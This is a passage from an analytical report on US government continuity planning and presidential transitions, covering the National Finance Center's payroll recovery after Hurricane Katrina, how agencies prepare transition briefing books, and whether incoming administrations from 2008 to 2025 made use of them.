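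The government has also offered an exercise for substitutes, called Vigilant Accord. *Continuity Operations Workshops*, a list of exercises, describes it as a full-scale exercise in which devolution staff test their plans, communications and capabilities. It could become a takeover exercise if the organizers required those staff to produce the function's normal outputs without help from the usual staff. None of the published accounts of Eagle Horizon reports that newcomers did this.

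### Payroll after Hurricane Katrina

The National Finance Center, part of the Department of Agriculture, processed the pay of more than 500,000 federal employees from an office in eastern New Orleans. When Hurricane Lili approached in October 2002, the center's director had nearly 100 staff ready to fly to another location and shut down the computers for a day, according to Nextgov's *NFC ready for Lili* (2002).

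Katrina was a much larger test. *The National Finance Center and Hurricane Katrina* (Hawk, 2006), written by the center's chief information officer, gives a day-by-day account. On Friday, 26 August 2005, the center activated its recovery organization and put advance teams on alert. On Saturday the teams left, and staff shipped the data tapes and completed the payroll. On Sunday managers shut the building and declared a disaster. Emergency operations began on Monday, the day the storm came ashore.

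The center subscribed to a recovery service that supplied a data center and 101 seats in Philadelphia and another 150 seats in Grand Prairie, Texas, enough for roughly one in six of the about 1,500 people who worked at the New Orleans site. Government Executive's *Hurricane takes toll on federal payroll facility* (2005) reported that by Wednesday the office had flooded and a department spokesman was not sure how many employees were in Philadelphia or on their way. Local telephones mostly did not work, but the out-of-town contact numbers the center had set up in advance did. The center had no single database for finding staff in shelters.

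The center was also about to add some 60,000 employees of the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard to its payroll. Its director, Jerry Lohfink, considered a delay, but learned that the previous payroll provider could no longer rebuild the employees' records in its own database. Route Fifty's *NFC's preparation paid off when Katrina hit New Orleans* (2005) rightly presents this as a story of good preparation, but the episode also shows how quickly an earlier operator can lose the ability to take work back. The previous provider had presumably run that payroll competently until a few weeks before, but its experience was of no use without the records.

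The center went ahead, and Hawk reports that it paid all 565,000 people on time. One credit union received the security agency's payroll tape late, according to CU Times' *Recently Opened New Orleans Office Delays TSA Employee Payroll* (2005). The tape normally came on a Thursday for payment the following Tuesday, and the credit union credited its members early, on Friday. On Friday, 9 September, it had no tape and no word of when one would come. The tape arrived on Monday, too late for the usual early payment but before the official payment date, so the report does not contradict Hawk's.

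The plan was less accurate about how long the center would need the recovery service. The service guaranteed its resources for six weeks, after which the center would have to share them, but the center needed them for about six months. Managers improvised by obtaining trailers in Atlanta, borrowing space in other Department of Agriculture offices, and using customers' premises in Birmingham and Fairfax. The center reopened in the New Orleans area in November, according to FedSmith's *National Finance Center Reopens* (2005), but most of its computer and payroll-processing staff were not due back until February. In the meantime, Lohfink's computer staff, who processed the payroll, worked from Philadelphia, Grand Prairie and Alexandria, Louisiana, according to Route Fifty's *Most of NFC's IT crew return to Big Easy* (2006).

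The work therefore stayed with the people who had always done it. Hawk says the managers and staff who built the plan also practiced it, and sees this as a reason it succeeded. They needed the plan mainly to get themselves, the tapes and the computers to the right places, because they already knew how to run payroll.

The center's staffing after the storm is better evidence about newcomers. Hawk reports 1,518 employees before the storm and 1,254 after it, a fall of 17 percent. He lists a "significant loss of institutional knowledge" that was "not easily replaced", and the center struggled to recruit. Even with an unusually well-rehearsed plan, it could not easily make up for the experienced people who left. This is no criticism of its planners, because continuity plans are not designed to store that kind of knowledge.

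The center followed the same pattern when a tornado damaged its premises in February 2017. Staff left within hours for a backup site in Bossier City, 350 miles away, and paid 650,000 people on time, according to the Department of Agriculture (USDA). About 182 employees worked at the site and 300 from home. The National Finance Center's *NFC Overview Brochure* advertises a weeklong exercise every year. The brochure is sales material, and its claim that the center "did not miss a beat" in 2005 leaves out the six-week assumption. Still, the center has successfully moved its payroll operation in two emergencies.

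### Remote work in 2020

When COVID-19 spread in March 2020, federal agencies sent large numbers of office staff home to work because it was no longer safe to fill the offices. Katrina had flooded a workplace and scattered its staff, but this time the offices and computers were intact. Most of the staff sent home kept the same jobs, log-ins and colleagues, and could still ask those colleagues for help. Few functions had to pass to anyone new.

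Telework was once a marginal part of continuity planning. GAO found that only one of 21 agencies had documented in its 2004 plan how it would perform some essential functions through telework. Agencies have since come to depend on it so much that FEMA's 2024 directive includes an annual telework test.

Working from home did not suit every function. Perry, drawing on the Defense Logistics Agency's continuity manager, reports that the agency's operations would have come to a standstill in 2020 if parts of the headquarters team had not relocated to Columbus, Ohio. The article does not explain why, though staff generally cannot do classified work at home. The manager is judging a program he runs, and by his account the agency moved its existing team rather than bringing in new people.

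The pandemic kept the Coast Guard from holding its usual continuity exercises for a couple of years, Shapiro notes. An agency that relied on devolution would have had less-practiced substitutes when its regular staff were most likely to fall ill. Neither the Coast Guard's account nor the logistics agency's describes a whole specialist team in hospital at once, which could have tested substitutes severely.

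### Whether the plans are only paperwork

A skeptic could argue from this record that agencies write plans mainly to satisfy inspectors. The unsigned plans and undocumented analyses of 2004 support that view, as does the 2006 exercise, after which half the agencies in GAO's sample could not show which functions they had performed. The skeptic could add that the New Orleans plan was wrong about how long the emergency would last, and that managers coped by finding space in friendly offices.

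The usual reply is that preparing the document matters more than the document itself, because the work introduces people to each other and exposes gaps while there is time to fix them. Some evidence supports both points. In New Orleans, contact numbers arranged beforehand worked when local lines failed. Hawk also credits the drills with letting staff handle the basics with little intervention, which freed managers to deal with surprises. The 2018 and 2019 exercises revealed unclear roles and problems with devolution and backup communications that a reader of the plans might well have missed.

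The reply is persuasive for people who took part in the planning. Hawk's evidence comes from an official describing his own organization's success, but the payments themselves support him. But someone who receives only the finished document gets neither the contacts nor the practice that the staff gained by making it. Agencies also have to fix the gaps they find. In 2004 ten agencies reported that they had changed their essential functions after validating them, but GAO could not confirm any of these changes from their documents.

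The National Finance Center had a written plan, regular drills and experienced staff, so its success does not show how much the plan itself contributed or how it would have worked without the other two. A badly documented exercise does not prove the skeptic right either, because it may still have taught the participants a good deal. A takeover exercise would help settle the matter, because the substitutes would have the plan but not the experience.

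## How briefing books for a new administration are prepared

A new administration takes over on a date known years in advance, so agencies can prepare more calmly than they can for an emergency. They write the briefing book for people who will direct the work while career staff continue to do it.

### The election-year calendar

The U.S. *Presidential Transition Act of 1963*, as amended through December 2022, requires each agency head to put a senior career employee in charge of the transition at least six months before a presidential election, and another in each major component. For the 2024 election, White House budget director Young's memorandum *Implementing the Presidential Transition Act* (2024) required 20 large agencies to name a transition director by 3 May and more than a hundred smaller bodies to name a contact. By July, about 155 agencies, boards and commissions had a transition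 lead, according to *Tips for federal agencies when creating transition briefing materials* (2024) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that advises agencies and candidates on transitions.

| Date | What was due in the 2024 cycle |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Agencies name a career official to lead the transition |
| 1 September | The General Services Administration and each candidate agree on office space and services |
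| 15 September | Agency heads have a succession plan for each senior political post |
| 1 October | The White House and each candidate agree on access to agency staff, buildings and documents |
| 1 November | Agencies finish their briefing materials |
| 5 November | Election |
| 20 January 2025 | Inauguration |

Agencies therefore finish the book before they know who will read it. It is useful even if the president is re-elected, because many leaders leave then too. On average, 46 percent of cabinet department officials from secretary down to undersecretary had left by six months into the second terms of Clinton, Bush and Obama, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Agency Transition Guide* (2023).

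The access agreement is the least certain item on the calendar, because the law requires it only "to the maximum extent practicable". The White House and Joe Biden's transition team signed theirs on 30 September 2020. It required the team to name each member in writing and confirm that the member had no disqualifying conflict of interest. Before sharing non-public information, an agency had to brief the member on confidentiality, obtain a signed statement about financial interests and make a written record of the disclosure. Donald Trump's team did not announce that it had signed an agreement until 26 November 2024, three weeks after the election, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Purpose and Process of Agency Review* (2024). Without an agreement, review teams cannot get non-public information about the decisions and risks an agency faces, even if its briefing book has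 been ready for weeks.

If more than one candidate is still in contention five days after a disputed election, agencies must try to give each of them equal access.

### What the law leaves open

The Act does not specify the contents of an agency's briefing materials, but it requires outgoing officials to prepare a classified summary for the president-elect that covers operational threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force.

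Agencies rely on guidance for everything else. *Guidance on Presidential Transition Preparations* (Miller and Whiteman, 2024) sets five minimum topics: an overview of the organization, the five to ten most pressing operational items after the inauguration, the budget, the current leadership, and matters involving Congress. None of the five covers how staff do their work, but agencies choose the format and any further topics.

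The same guidance limits how frank a book can be. As a general principle, agencies may give review teams what they would release to anyone under the Freedom of Information Act, but should leave out "pre-decisional or deliberative information". A reader might learn that a decision on a pipeline is due in February, but not that the staff lean toward refusing it, or why. Review teams can get such material separately under the access agreement, subject to the safeguards just described.

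Agencies had to certify by 1 November 2024 that they had prepared their materials. Certification confirms that a briefing book exists, but not that anyone could use it. The Act also does not require a later report on what went well or badly, as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Agency Preparation for Transitions Act of 2024* (2024) points out. The committee backed a bill that would have required agencies to finish the briefing materials earlier and GAO to review the transition after each inauguration. GAO had reviewed the previous change of administration in 2017, though no law required it to.

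Some agencies produce no briefing book. The Memory Hole 2, a website that publishes government records, lists several that replied to a request for their transition briefings that they could find none or did not have to write any. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission explained that no transition team had arranged to visit. The Drug Enforcement Administration is also on the list, but its parent, the Justice Department, can cover it in the department's book.

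### Who drafts the book and who clears it

The transition director manages the project, and the offices that run the programs draft much of the text. In the 2016 cycle, about half of the directors on the government-wide transition council came from their agency's administration or management office. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a senior policy official instead.

Under the Department of Homeland Security's plan for 2016, for example, the transition office designed a standard paper in May and assigned the drafting to the department's components, which had until October to finish. In each component, a senior career official was responsible for the final text, and a less senior employee made sure it was delivered. The department's transition officer then had to ensure that any material going to a transition team complied with privacy and information-sharing law. The plan required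 components to identify gaps as well as successes, though getting them to report gaps can be difficult. An agency head typically appoints a high-ranking political appointee to oversee the transition director, and that appointee's own administration may be responsible for some of the gaps. However, the Partnership reports that in many agencies this appointee takes little part in the daily work.

Standard forms keep the contributions comparable. Homeland Security asked each component for ten slides, including an account of an average day. The Coast Guard's average day included 45 search-and-rescue cases and 10 lives saved. Such figures quickly show the size of the job, but they would not help anyone decide which boat to send to a rescue.

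EPA limited its issue papers to two pages. The author summarized the issue, listed the coming decisions with their dates, gave the background, checked off which outside groups were likely to call, and set out options. Offices that shared a paper did not have to agree on the options. This rule was sensible because wording that every office could accept might have hidden a disagreement the new administrator would have to settle.

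Moving hundreds of drafts through review is a separate clerical problem. The Department of Veterans Affairs solved it in 2016 by adapting software that some of its offices used to approve travel requests. In 2020 Homeland Security kept a list of every document the transition team requested and sent the team an updated copy each day. Staff typically took 48 hours to find or write a document and clear it.

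The Partnership advises agencies to start from the previous cycle's book and to end each transition with a report on what worked, what did not and where the files are. That report is in effect a handover file for the next transition team. Experienced people matter too. About half the members of the 2020 transition council had led their agency's planning in 2016. At EPA, the person who had managed the document site in 2016 helped the new team restore and update it.

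### The short binder and the owner's manual

Agencies have often written two versions of the briefing book, because their two groups of readers want different things. One group, the agency review team, usually stays four or five weeks. Its members want to know which decisions the new president will face in the first 100 to 200 days, where an early success is possible and what could go wrong. They also collect material to prepare nominees for Senate hearings.

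The binder for this team therefore has to be short. The model the transition council endorsed in 2016 contains an organization chart, biographies of senior staff, the budget, the relevant congressional committees, and practical details such as parking. The most useful part for a newcomer is probably the calendar of deadlines in the first 30, 60 and 90 days, with a one- or two-page paper on each critical topic. The model also covers pending decisions and how the agency approves them. The Defense Department shortened the model further, to one-page summaries and two-page papers on five to ten priority issues.

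The longer version, which transition staff call the "owner's manual", is for the appointees who will lead the agency. The Partnership for Public Service's *Agency “Owner’s Manual” Template* (2024) divides it into 12 parts. The manual adds the agency's history, lawsuits, regulations, critical audits and order of succession, and the common obstacles to getting a policy through. Workforce tables show the share of employees who could retire and the share of positions that are vacant. A part on emergencies covers who does what, which decisions leaders must make, and the continuity arrangements.

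Some of this material gives an agency's leader practical instructions. In 2016, for example, EPA explained which internal authority a leader needed for actions ranging from issuing a regulation to publishing information on the agency's website. A new administrator could use that explanation immediately. But the template has no part for the procedures staff follow to inspect a factory or pay a claim.

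The Partnership also urges agencies to explain why a fact matters. The FBI did this in 2016 with a world map that colored its overseas offices by opening year, so that readers would ask why the newest ones were where they were. Charles Margiotta, an agent who helped create the map, said the aim of the bureau's issue papers was to "entice the reader to reach out to us". In 2020 the Treasury put mostly plain facts in its binders and held more than 100 virtual briefings where the review team could work out what the facts meant for policy.

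These are good ways to teach a busy person who has a staff, but they leave much of the explanation to conversation, so someone who inherited only the binder would miss it.

### What a reader can do with a published book

The Justice Department has published one part of its 2024 briefing materials. *Department of Justice Overview* (Lauria, 2024) describes the department's 40 components in about 160 pages. A typical entry gives the component's history, mission and main functions, followed by a chart of its senior people and sometimes a map of its offices.

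The entry for the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, takes up three pages. It lists two major functions, deciding immigration cases at the trial and appeal levels and supporting the judges who do so. The chart gives 2,850 authorized positions and about 2,700 staff, shows the director's post as vacant, and names the deputy director. The map shows the courts, from Guam to Puerto Rico.

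A new attorney general could use these pages to find out whom to call, learn that the courts need a director, and follow a conversation about the courts. But they would be little help to someone who had to open the Omaha court on Monday morning, because the entry does not explain how staff assign cases to judges, what to do when an interpreter fails to appear, or which hearings cannot wait. The charts also leave out many employees below the senior executive ranks. Lauria warns that some of these employees are key staff, and they may well be the people who could answer such questions.

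A reader can spot some risks from the staffing figures. The Bureau of Prisons had 42,398 authorized positions but only 35,446 employees, a shortfall of 16 percent. That could be serious, but the figures don't show which prisons are short of guards or how wardens cope. The overview has no sections on budgets, pending decisions or the first 90 days, though the department may well have covered them elsewhere in the set.

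The National Archives has been more specific about coming problems. The contents list of its 2016 book includes separate papers on a critical shortage of storage space and a 2017 deadline for records on the Kennedy assassination (National Archives, 2016). A redacted, 73-page public copy of its *Transition Briefing Book* (2024) includes a warning that the agency "is not equipped" for the extra visitors expected for the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. The book is dated 6 December 2024, so new leaders had about a year and a half to find money or change the plans. They could direct that work from a few good pages, provided the agency still had people who knew how to manage the crowds.

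### Australia, Britain and New Zealand

Australian civil servants write two sets of briefs during an election campaign, each tailored to one potential government's platform, and give the winner its set. British departments also prepare for more than one result, and senior officials may talk to the opposition before the vote. A few American agencies have done something similar. In 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services followed both candidates' positions on health care and gave Trump's team ten priorities based on his promises, with the names of career staff to consult. These briefs let ministers start on their program sooner but depend heavily on permanent officials. A new British government replaces its ministers and their political advisers, a few hundred people at most, while an American president makes more than 4,000 appointments.

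New Zealand's departments write a briefing for each incoming minister and usually publish it later with some passages withheld. Outsiders can then see what officials chose to tell the minister, whereas in the United States they often have to file a records request to see such material. But officials who expect publication have a reason to soften their warnings or save them for a meeting. Publication also makes the briefings easier to judge as documents, but it cannot show whether a minister found them useful or could have managed without the department's staff.

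### The career officials who fill the gap

New American appointees arrive slowly. About 1,200 of the president's appointments need Senate confirmation, and the Partnership suggests filling the top 100 by the end of April and another 300 to 400 by the August recess. An administration that met both targets would still have filled fewer than half of the 1,200 posts by late summer. Some holders of fixed terms stay on, and a president can send in other appointees on the first day, including temporary ones who serve for up to 120 days. But somebody has to exercise the authority of the empty posts, and the succession plans due on 15 September are meant to provide for this.

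*Implementing the Presidential Transition Act* (Vought, 2020) reprints the 2016 version of the act, which required agency heads to designate a "qualified career employee" to act in each political post they considered critical. In 2020 the U.S. Congress instead required agencies to have a succession plan for every senior political post. The new rule covers more posts, but its wording doesn't require successors to be qualified or to be career officials.

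Agencies still rely on career staff. The law requires the transition council to make sure agencies adequately prepare career employees who will fill political posts, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* describes these employees as leading agencies on an interim basis. Homeland Security's 2016 plan called for identifying and training its career successors by July. For the 2024 transition, the department planned two exercises on handling threats and emergencies, according to the General Services Administration's *2024 Presidential Transition Activities* (2024). "Ready to Act" was for career successors and agency heads who would stay through the transition, and "Ready to Lead" was for the incoming leaders.

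Succession plans may do more for continuity than the briefing book. A career deputy named as successor has legal authority to act and, after 15 years in the office, can make decisions on the first afternoon, already knowing which colleague to ask and which deadlines are firm. An agency with a succession plan but no book would probably keep working, though its new leaders would learn more slowly. If the posts were empty, papers that needed a signature would pile up until someone arrived, even if the book were excellent. This judgment is based on how the arrangements work, not on measured results.

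Succession plans also have weaknesses. Agencies certify that they have completed them, but this doesn't show outsiders whether the successors are ready. A new president can also choose a different acting official, within the limits of the Vacancies Reform Act. And a successor who moves up leaves another job to fill. In the Justice Department's overview, the top post in the Tax Division is vacant, and the chart shows David Hubbert heading the division while also filling a deputy's position. One person can do this for a while, but if many experienced officials left at the same time as the appointees, an agency would run out of successors to name.

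## Whether new administrations have used their briefing books

A new administration does not have to read the briefing books that agencies write for it, and nobody keeps a systematic record of whether it does. The evidence comes from interviews, memoirs and news reports, and much of it comes from the officials who wrote the briefing books and would like to think their work mattered. Even so, the four changes of president since 2008 differ enough to be worth comparing.

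| Transition | What the outgoing side wrote | Who received it | Signs of use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09, Bush to Obama | 40 national security memoranda, contingency plans | Incoming national security staff | Strong for the contingency plans, thin for the memoranda | Both teams handled a threat on Inauguration Day together |
| 2016–17, Obama to Trump | Energy Department briefings, a pandemic playbook | A small, late review team; incoming White House staff | Weak for both | The Energy Department kept working; the White House used other plans in 2020 |
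| 2020–21, Trump to Biden | Agency briefing books | About 500 reviewers, nearly all working remotely | Thousands of follow-up calls and meetings | A fast start, but a late budget |
| 2024–25, Biden to Trump | Agency briefing books | Review teams, from mid-December | Agencies gave briefings, often to people who had worked there before | Rapid executive orders and reassigned career officials |

### 2008–09: memoranda and a joint exercise

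George W. Bush told his chief of staff, Joshua Bolten, to start planning the handover almost a year before the 2008 election. The National Security Council, whose staff coordinate foreign and defense policy for the president, wrote 40 memoranda for Barack Obama's team, each on one country or issue. Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, said in a talk reported by Ward (2009) that each memo set out what the administration had found, its strategy, what it thought it had accomplished and what work remained. A chronology and the source documents followed each memo. Southern Methodist University's Center for Presidential History now holds more than 700 documents from the set in its online archive, *The Transition*.

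The attachments were valuable because a new president's staff otherwise inherit few files. The political scientist Martha Joynt Kumar explains in *Before the Oath* (2015) that White House records leave with the outgoing president by law, and only the counsel's office and the National Security Council keep files that their successors can use. According to the White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024), Hadley's staff left the council copies of Bush's directives and summaries of what senior officials had concluded in their meetings. A newcomer could look up what the government had already decided instead of relying on anyone's memory.

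It is harder to show that Obama's staff acted on the memos. *From George to Barack* (Baker 2023) describes a good example, the declassified Iraq memo. Brett McGurk, who wrote it, warned that the gains of the past two years could unravel, and reported that Iraqi leaders would want some American forces to stay for training and support after the agreed withdrawal in 2011. Obama more or less kept the withdrawal date and tried to negotiate a training and support force, but the talks collapsed. These events are consistent with Obama's staff having read the memo, but also with their having asked McGurk, who went on to work for Obama.

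The Russia memo shows a different limit, which is that readers who agree with a correct warning still need a way to stop the danger. The memo stated that the United States must prevent Russian challenges to Ukraine's territory, particularly in Crimea, and Russia seized Crimea five years later.

*Hand-Off* (Hadley, Feaver and colleagues, 2023) publishes thirty of the memos with postscripts by former Bush officials. The postscripts are fairly self-critical, but they assess Bush's foreign policy and how it turned out, not whether the memos helped the people who received them. In an interview for Law & Liberty's *Passing the Baton*, William Inboden, one of the editors, compared the exercise to grading your own report card. He also estimated roughly that about 90 percent of national security operations carry on under a new president, even one from the other party, though he had left the administration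 a year before the handover. If his estimate is close, soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers continued most of the work from Bush to Obama, whatever the new White House staff had read.

The contingency plans are more likely to have been useful. They set out how the government might respond to events that would need swift action. Obama's choice for national security adviser, James Jones, took them to Chicago in early December 2008 and built a simulated crisis around them for the president-elect and the officials chosen so far. In early January, about fifty people from the outgoing and incoming administrations met at the White House for a larger exercise, in which terrorists had planted bombs in several American cities. Each Obama official sat next to the person they were about to replace, and the two worked through the problem together. They could use the plan for practice, and the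 outgoing official could explain anything it left out.

A real case came about four days before the inauguration, when intelligence agencies picked up signs of a possible attack on the crowd in Washington by al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. On the morning of 20 January, senior officials of both administrations spent about three hours on the threat in the White House Situation Room. Hillary Clinton, the incoming secretary of state, asked what Obama should do if a bomb went off at the back of the crowd during his speech. Those present thought he should stay and finish unless he was in immediate danger, and his own advisers passed that view on to him. The threat disappeared before he had to decide.

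Kumar argues that this meeting went well because the two teams had prepared thoroughly, with written material and one-on-one conversations. That seems fair, and Jones called the whole transition close to ideal. But the newcomers never had to manage the crisis alone. Bush's officials were in charge until noon, and the defense secretary, Robert Gates, kept his job under Obama. Bolten later admitted it was unclear how the two sides would have handled an attack at the moment of transfer.

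### 2016–17: the Energy Department and the pandemic playbook

The success of the 2008–09 transition depended on the incoming team wanting help. Incoming teams have not always been willing to hear advice from departing officials (Partnership for Public Service, 2020).

Donald Trump replaced the head of his first transition team, Chris Christie, within days of the election, and the new leaders had to start over, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The 2020-21 Presidential Transition* (2022). In *The Fifth Risk*, Michael Lewis (2018) reports that Energy Department staff cleared desks and parking spaces for a few dozen visitors they expected the morning after the election, but nobody came. Some weeks later Thomas Pyle, who ran an energy lobbying group, arrived to lead the review and met the outgoing secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the deputy secretary, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall.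 Sherwood-Randall told Lewis that Pyle stayed an hour, took no notes and never asked to meet them again. Pyle's team later sent the department a list of 74 questions, including requests for the names of employees who had attended meetings on climate policy. The department refused to supply the names.

Lewis tells the story mostly through departing officials, some of whom disliked the new administration, and their account covers the review team more than the appointees who came afterward. Rick Perry, Trump's nominee for secretary, had once proposed abolishing the department. At his Senate hearing in January 2017, Perry said he regretted the proposal because of briefings he had received on what the department did. The briefings taught him about the department's functions but did not equip him to perform any of them, and its career staff and contractors continued to look after the weapons stockpile.

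The pandemic playbook is a more demanding case because it was meant to guide action. Obama's National Security Council staff wrote the 69-page document in 2016, after the government's uneven response to Ebola. Dan Diamond and Nahal Toosi described it in *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook*, a March 2020 Politico article. For each stage of an outbreak, the playbook listed the questions to ask, the decisions to make and the agencies responsible. One question was whether health workers had enough protective equipment. If they did, officials were to work out how they would know if supplies were running short. If not, officials were to consider releasing equipment from the national stockpile.

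This document is much closer to instructions than the four-part memos of 2008, but it is still meant for people who direct a response. An official could learn from it that masks were the next concern, but would need experienced people in the health department to find, buy and ship them.

The outgoing team also rehearsed the problem with its successors. On 13 January 2017, at least 30 incoming Trump officials joined their Obama counterparts for an exercise. In one scenario, a new strain of influenza spread from Asia and Europe and left hospitals short of ventilators and drugs. Toosi, Diamond and Daniel Lippman reported three years later that about two-thirds of the Trump participants had since left the government. By the time COVID-19 arrived, the government had lost most of what those officials learned in the exercise. A 2018 reorganization had also closed the National Security Council's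 separate office for global health security and moved its work into other offices.

Trump officials did not follow the playbook in early 2020. A National Security Council official told Politico that staff knew of it but considered it dated, and that later biodefense policies had superseded it. In May 2020 the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, made a similar argument, citing a 2018 preparedness plan and a large exercise in 2019. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, had claimed that Obama's team left no plan, but withdrew the claim within days.

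The official reply has merit, because governments are supposed to revise their plans, and a team that used a three-year-old document in place of a better one would be making a mistake. But the replacement may not have been better in practice, because the newer plans had not yet solved the problems that the older playbook tried to address. The 2019 exercise, called Crimson Contagion, simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge and states struggled to get supplies, according to a draft report by the Department of Health and Human Services that The New York Times obtained in March 2020.

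Using the playbook might not have saved many lives. One of the worst early failures was a faulty coronavirus test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose laboratories had long experience with such work. A checklist for White House staff could not have fixed the test, though it might have led someone to ask about testing a week or two earlier, which could have helped a good deal.

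### 2020–21: late access and remote briefings

In 2020 the problem was getting access to the agencies. Trump refused to concede, and the General Services Administration did not recognize Joe Biden as the winner until 23 November. The agencies could not start work with Biden's team before then, so the team got 57 days for the transition instead of the 78 it had expected. *Joseph Biden's Effective Presidential Transition* (Kumar 2021) reports that career staff had the briefing books ready and began discussions once the decision came.

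Biden's planners had foreseen the delay and listed it among about 70 "unconventional challenges" the previous spring. While they waited, their review teams interviewed hundreds of former officials and outside experts. The teams had about 500 members, nearly 76 percent of whom had worked in government before. In all, they made some 3,500 calls and held about 2,200 meetings, even though they already had briefing books or would soon receive them. The reviewers seem to have used the books much as the FBI had hoped in 2016, as a starting point for questions.

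Nearly all of this took place by telephone or video because of the pandemic. Chris Lu, who led the review of the Labor Department, thought the career staff had provided everything the team needed. But he missed the chance meetings in a corridor, when an official might mention something they would not raise in front of a large group. Briefing books are even more likely to leave out such remarks, because they are written for a wide readership.

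Biden's reviewers complained that political appointees at the Defense Department, the Environmental Protection Agency, the trade representative's office and the White House budget office denied them meetings or budget information. The budget director, Russell Vought, replied that his office's staff worked for the current administration until its last day and would not help draft its successor's budget. His refusal departed from custom, though it is understandable, since career analysts have limited hours and the sitting president has first claim on them.

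In this dispute, the newcomers wanted career analysts to work out what Biden's proposals would cost, and no written summary of the budget office's structure and deadlines could replace that work. Biden's budget came out on 28 May 2021, and the new administration blamed its timing on the lack of cooperation. That can only be part of the explanation, because although Trump's first budget appeared in mid-March, the three presidents before him published theirs in April or May without such a dispute.

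Access to live information also mattered. Biden's team could not attend the government's coronavirus task force meetings until 11 January, and did not get access to the software that tracked vaccine distribution until mid-January. A briefing book finished by 1 November could not have contained January's vaccine figures.

The transition team had produced overview briefings and proposed budgets for almost 100 agencies, along with a large body of policy work. Members later told the Partnership for Public Service that significant portions of this policy work never reached the officials who took office. Some papers were exploratory or sensitive. Staff held back others because they would have become public records once an agency received them, and some papers got lost. The new officials either redid the analysis or went without it.

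This happened within one friendly, well-organized team that had studied the same failure in earlier transitions. Knowledge was passed on better when the people who had it moved into the government too. Cecilia Muñoz, who helped run the agency reviews, had deliberately recruited people who were likely to get jobs in the departments they studied, and several did. The administration also swore in 1,136 appointees on its first day, many of whom had served under earlier presidents.

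### 2024–25: a team that thought it needed less help

Trump's second transition was unusual because many members of the incoming team had worked in the same agencies only four years earlier. *The 2024-25 Presidential Transition*, by Monti, Blachman and Haddad (2025) of the Partnership for Public Service, is the fullest account. It draws on interviews with participants from both campaigns, the Biden White House and the agencies.

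The team signed its agreement with the Biden White House on 26 November and one with the Justice Department on 4 December. Review teams began arriving at agencies in mid-December, about six weeks after the agencies were ready for them. Far fewer members than usual obtained security clearances, and members without one could not receive classified briefings.

The team never signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which would have supplied office space, money, computers and government email addresses. It worked from private servers instead. Agencies then had trouble handing over material they had already prepared, because their security rules did not let them send sensitive information to private accounts. They also struggled to tell who was asking, because messages came from several domains and some senders were not genuine. Some people who were not on any official list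 came to agencies and asked for access, and a few said they belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project.

Monti and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for these departures from custom. The team had experience and knowledge from Trump's first term, and it may not have trusted the outgoing administration or the agencies. They are more definite that the team refused to sign with the General Services Administration because it feared that signing would oblige it to disclose its donors and the members of its review teams.

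Experience plausibly explains why reviewers would want fewer introductory briefings. Career officials told the researchers that many reviewers had worked in the agencies they were reviewing, renewed old relationships and often asked "second-order questions", which people ask when they already know the basics. But experience does not explain why a team would turn down secure email or arrive too late to ask many of those questions. Distrust and the wish to avoid disclosure are better explanations for those choices.

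The team also brought its own documents. Veterans of the first term had spent years writing policy plans at think tanks, including the America First Policy Institute, which had at least 73 former staff in the administration by May 2025. The plans helped Trump issue executive orders at a record rate early in his term. But they covered what to change, and the outsiders who wrote them lacked current officials' knowledge of how the work was going. Monti and colleagues warn that this could have left blind spots. It is unclear whether the appointees also read the agencies' briefing books. The agencies offered and gave briefings, but none of the people interviewed seems to have described an appointee using a book after taking office.

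The changes that followed affected career staff more than appointees. Agencies had succession plans ready, but the new administration filled some of the posts with its own acting officials. Within days of the inauguration, acting political leaders also moved members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers, into other jobs. The law bars such involuntary moves for 120 days after a new agency head or political supervisor takes up an appointment. But the government's personnel office does not count naming an acting official as an appointment, so the 120 days had not begun.

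Several transition directors said the speed surprised them, and some executives took on roles they had neither expected nor prepared for. The briefing book was little use to these executives, who were now newcomers too, because it was written for political leaders who would have experienced managers under them. An executive who takes over an unfamiliar office needs immediate operational details, such as which payments are due the next day.

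### Why smooth transitions prove little about the books

Career staff kept running the agencies in all four transitions. Social Security payments went out and air traffic controllers went to work in both the friendly handover of 2009 and the bitter one of 2021. This makes it very hard to tell what the briefing books contributed. The Energy Department's weapons program continued even though, according to outgoing officials, the department's first reviewers ignored their briefings. Most national security operations would probably have continued whether or not Obama's staff studied their memos.

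Even a perfect match between good briefing books and good transitions across four cases would not show that the books were the cause, because an administration that prepares its documents carefully is likely to prepare everything else carefully too. The Bush White House wrote careful memos, but it also arranged face-to-face meetings, ran a joint exercise, started security clearances early and had a successor who welcomed the help. Any of these could explain why the handover went well.

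The books could still be useful. They could improve decisions in ways that nobody notices, such as by helping officials meet a deadline or avoid a lawsuit, and they could matter most in a disaster that did not occur. The Inauguration Day threat came close to being such a test. But the record supports only the claim that written material helped when newcomers used it in conversation or in an exercise with people who knew the work. There is no clear case in which newcomers ran a function from written material alone.

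The next transition may be more revealing. Monti and colleagues argue that safeguards for ethics, transparency and security will be especially important in the 2028 transition because the government has lost "vast amounts of expertise" through staff cuts since January 2025. New leaders who arrive in January 2029 may find fewer people who can explain what is in their briefing books.

### What happens when the staff change too

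Most staff stay when the leaders change in an American transition. A new mayor in a Brazilian town can replace far more of the people who deliver services, and two studies have used this to measure the harm turnover causes.

Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, studied schools run by municipal governments. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Towns that vote out the mayor's party may differ in many ways from towns that keep it, but the result of a very close election is close to chance, so these two groups should have been alike in other respects.

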